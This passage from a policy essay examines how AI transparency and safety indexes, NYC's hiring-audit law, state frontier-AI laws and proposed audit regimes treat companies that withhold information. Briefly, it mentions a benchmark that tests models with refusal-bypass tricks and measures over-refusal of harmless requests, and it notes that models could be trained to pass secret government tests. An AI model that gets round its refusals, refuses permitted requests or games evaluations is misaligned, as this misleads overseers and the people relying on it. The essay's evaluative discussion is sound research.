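Anyone who ranks AI companies or writes rules for them has to decide how to treat information that a company does not publish. Their decision can help or hurt companies that publish less.

Suppose two developers run the same ten safety tests, and each developer's model passes seven and fails three. The open developer publishes all ten results, while the closed one publishes only four of its passes.

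| Scoring rule | Open developer | Closed developer | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the published failures | 3 | 0 | Closed |
| Take passes as a share of published results | 70% | 100% | Closed |
| Give a point for each published result, good or bad | 10 | 4 | Open |
| Give a point for each published pass and none for a missing result | 7 | 4 | Open |
| Run the ten tests independently and count the passes | 7 | 7 | Neither |

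News coverage of faults works like the first rule, because journalists can report only the failures they know about. The two best-known scorecards of AI companies do much less to protect companies that don't disclose information.

### What the transparency index rewards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclose about their main AI model and how they run it. A company gets one point for each item it discloses, out of 100, such as its data sources, the energy it used in training or the results of its risk tests. It gets the point whether the result is flattering or embarrassing, and no point if it doesn't disclose the item.

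Since 2025, a company can also earn a point on the index by saying that it does not have the information and naming who does, such as the cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. It usually earns the point too if it clearly explains that a contract forbids disclosure. The index therefore treats companies that cannot answer differently from those that choose not to.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Did it write its own report for the index? |
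|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No |
| Google | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No |
| Meta | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | No |
| Mistral | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No |
| xAI | 14 | No |

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of this gap arises because companies can report things that outsiders could not have found. The gap was smaller on six items that depend on public material, such as code or terms of use, where the two groups averaged 4.6 and 3.5 points.

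A company can also avoid a score altogether. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and 16 did not send a report. They scored six of those anyway because of the companies' importance. The other ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, got no score. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The index names most of the unscored companies, but none of them appear in the ranking.

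### How much of the fall in scores is real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but Stanford HAI notes that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, while 55 were completely new. Many of the revised items were stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by loosely describing what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have.

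The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Without them the average would have been 49, so these four account for about half of the fall.

It is fairer to compare only the nine companies that the paper assessed in both years. Its figures give both scores for eight of them, and their average fell from 53 to 47. The ninth, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly. The six-point drop is about a third of the headline drop, and it still reflects both stricter questions and real changes in disclosure. Some companies' scores changed much more, with IBM gaining 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

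Stricter criteria cannot explain all of the decline. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. To measure how much of the decline does come from stricter criteria, researchers would have to score the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 questions.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, grades companies on their safety practices as well as on what they disclose. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts read public material on nine companies and the companies' answers to a survey, then graded each company in six areas. The published method has no fixed mark for missing information, so each expert decides how much it matters. Missing information can lower a company's grades directly, because 10 of the 37 indicators concern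 information sharing, according to a two-page summary from the institute. It can also lower them indirectly if the experts have no safety plan to assess.

In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last.

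Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba and the three companies that failed did not answer the survey. This does not prove that the three failed because they did not answer. Alibaba avoided an F without answering, Mistral's models did poorly on safety benchmarks, and the experts found large gaps in the tests xAI had run.

The index also shows how disclosure can expose a company to criticism. The experts criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. A company that had never published such a pledge could not be criticized for weakening it. Yet those four companies took the top four places, so the criticism seems to have hurt their scores less than silence hurt other companies'.

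Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, because customers who download a model can add their own safeguards. That is a reasonable objection to grading the model's own safeguards, but a less convincing defence of publishing no safety framework, since a developer can release both an open model and a framework. Mistral's 18 points in the transparency index were for Medium 3, a closed model, so openness cannot explain that score. Another reservation about the grades is that several of the experts are prominent advocates on AI risk.

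Developers gain nothing by withholding their own test results if a ranking's publisher does the testing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which uses common tricks to get around refusals. These tests don't cover security, unreleased models or what a company would do in an emergency.

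### Have bad marks made companies disclose more?

Low scores seem to have prompted some disclosures. The average score in the first transparency index, in 2023, was 37. The following year the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and Amazon's rose from 12 to 39.

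Company disclosures about protecting model weights from theft are more direct evidence. Of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration, 11 had published nothing on this subject by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index led some of them to disclose them.

High scores did not keep companies transparent, however. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. The number of companies that submitted reports fell from 14 to 7 in a year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the full 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

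Customers may give companies a stronger incentive to disclose than rankings do. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build products on a model. IBM advertises the trustworthiness of its models to such buyers. Disclosure may help these companies win sales.

The reasons companies give for withholding information are little evidence that earlier criticism led them to do so, though a company might not admit that it feared bad publicity. Anthropic said the information for 27 items was proprietary. Google cited trade secrets, the risk of attackers tampering with training data, and a lack of standard ways to measure environmental impact. Wan and colleagues think legal risk matters too, because copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and people harmed by a model could use its published risk tests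 in court. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk tests at release.

The safety index may also have had some influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies showed little interest in the survey at first, but more than half completed the latest one. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, though it may have published the framework to prepare for approaching American and European legal deadlines.

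### New York City's hiring law

Fines for failing to disclose information are a weak threat if companies can decide whether the law covers them. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

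According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only when an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore conclude that it is exempt.

The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), the posted results must also state how many people's demographic category is unknown. Without that number, readers could not tell whether a ratio described nearly all the applicants or only a few. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do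 not specify, among other things, how the auditor gets access to the software or whether the audit covers the whole hiring process.

Few employers posted anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no posted audit may not use such software, may consider itself exempt, or may be ignoring the rules. As in Dye's argument, this uncertainty protects employers that disclose nothing.

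Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators have long treated lower ratios as a sign of possible discrimination. The software may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse ratios may have kept them private.

An employer with a ratio of 0.7 has a legal reason not to post its audit, because the audit would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The fine for not posting can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. But if the city has only a 1 per cent chance of noticing, the expected fine is about $5,500, which is probably less than the cost of defending one discrimination case.

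DLA Piper suggests that employers have lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can prevent opponents from obtaining the review. The advice is meant to help employers find gaps in compliance, not hide poor ratios, but it reflects the same concern that others could use a company's records against it.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency otherwise depended on complaints, but 75 per cent of test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the agency. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers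 had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

Employers that posted nothing were therefore much harder to catch than those that posted an audit, which the city could check. This fits the selection claim. The penalty for posting an audit was probably small, since the agency missed most of the problems in the audits it read. It could grow if the agency reads audits more carefully but gets no better at finding employers that post nothing.

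The agency has agreed to improve how it handles complaints and to use interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. The city could also require every large employer to state whether it uses such software. This would be a small burden for honest employers, and a false statement would be easier to punish than silence.

### Which developers the rules cover

State laws on the most advanced AI leave developers less room to exempt themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also requires yearly independent audits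 from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws apply whether or not a developer releases its model weights.

The laws still let companies choose between precise and vague promises. A developer that promises only to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to catch breaking its promise than one that publishes an exact danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds. The laws' effect may therefore depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

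The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from preparing some of the technical documents that closed developers must prepare for regulators and customers. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open licence, with its weights and information about its design and use. It must still publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which include the most powerful ones.

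This partly compensates smaller open developers for extra scrutiny, but publishing weights does not make up for everything else a developer might withhold. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all had open-weight flagship models in the 2025 transparency index, and they averaged only about 30 points. The duty to summarize training data should help, because it is one of the subjects companies disclose least about.

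The American federal government tests some models before release. It has decided not to publish the framework it uses, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 so that officials could assess the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). An opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, objects that only a handful of large companies will learn the criteria.

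Officials may have good security reasons to keep some tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them. But outsiders cannot check whether the framework treats open and closed models equally, or whether officials are stricter with companies that volunteer bad results. A developer that does not know the criteria also cannot predict whether a disclosure will help or harm it.

### Which link each remedy repairs

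The earlier worked example, in which two products have 100 faults each, helps to compare possible remedies. An auditor has a 0.8 probability of examining the transparent product and finds half its faults if it does. For the opaque product, the probability is 0.4 and the auditor finds a tenth of the faults.

| Rule | Expected published faults, transparent product | Expected published faults, opaque product |
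|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 40 | 4 |
| Auditors must examine both products | 50 | 10 |
| Auditors get equally good access to both | 40 | 20 |
| Auditors must examine both, with equally good access | 50 | 50 |

The two products would look equally faulty only if audits were mandatory and access were equal. Mandatory audits alone would leave the transparent product looking five times as faulty as the opaque one, and equal access alone would leave it looking twice as faulty.

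#### Audits for all large developers

Mandatory audits fix the selection link, at least among the companies they cover. The United States has taken a voluntary step in this direction. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed in September 2026 to internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

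Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says Washington is considering giving it legal force. The accord includes one of the three companies that failed the safety index, but not DeepSeek or Mistral.

Brundage and colleagues note that there are too few qualified auditors to audit every leading developer, and that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to check the auditors' work. Companies that hire their own auditors may also prefer lenient ones, as the plants in Gujarat apparently did. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for other ways to pay auditors.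 Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would be one way to stop companies choosing their own.

#### Random selection

Random audits also correct selection bias, and they cost less because a regulator examines only some companies. They would suit New York City, where thousands of employers may use hiring software. But auditors spend time on companies they have no reason to suspect, so a regulator would do better, as in Gujarat, to choose only a small share at random.

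There are few enough leading AI developers to audit them all, so random selection is more useful for choosing what to examine inside each company, such as particular models, test records or incident files. A company would find it harder to prepare only its best records if it did not know which ones auditors would request.

#### Guaranteed access

Auditors with more access depend less on a company's own disclosures to detect problems. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. Level 1, the best current practice, still depends heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but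 levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

The main objection is that auditors could leak trade secrets or information that would help someone steal or misuse a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The lie-detection test by Goyal and colleagues also suggests that auditors may not always need the whole model.

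Confidentiality also limits what the public learns. Under the proposal, company boards and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while outsiders might see only a summary or a redacted version. If companies can decide what to redact, an opaque developer could still look better in public than in the full report.

#### Legal protection for researchers

Uninvited auditors need legal protection more than invited ones. A safe harbour is a legal rule or a company's promise that protects researchers from lawsuits or other penalties when they test a system in good faith. It could improve selection and detection, because the threat of legal action discourages audits of the companies that do not welcome them. A law would be more useful here than a company's promise, because an uncooperative developer is unlikely to make that promise.

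Someone who breaks into a system could falsely claim to be a researcher, and a careless test could harm users who then have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues want protection only for people who follow established practices, and they want harmed users to still have someone to hold liable. Even a well-designed safe harbour gives researchers no new data. If it makes all testing safer for researchers, they may still spend most of their time on the systems that are easiest to examine.

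#### Leniency for self-reporting

Smaller fines for companies that report their own faults give them less reason to hide those faults. The record of the EPA's Audit Policy suggests this approach works poorly unless companies also fear being caught.

Leniency is also a weaker incentive to report when the fine is small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. Waiving it would hardly influence a large developer worried about lawsuits, customers and headlines. Raising the fine would make leniency more valuable, but it would also make reporting riskier for any company unsure whether it would qualify for leniency. Regulators could reduce that uncertainty by publishing in advance how much they would reduce the fine.

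#### Burden of proof on the opaque

The strongest remedy is to penalize firms for withholding information, as Lambin and Raizonville suggested in proposing that firms should have to prove their innocence. Licensing does this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, so a developer that withheld its evidence would delay its own product. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials block a dangerous release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

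Governments can apply the same idea more gently when they buy AI, since an opaque developer could still sell to other customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

These rules can punish a developer that has a safe model and good reasons to keep information private. Letting the developer show its evidence to a regulator in confidence would partly solve this problem. The regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, since no set of tests can prove that a model will never cause harm. Small developers would find the paperwork hardest to afford. A national licence is also hard to enforce against a foreign developer once anyone can download its model.
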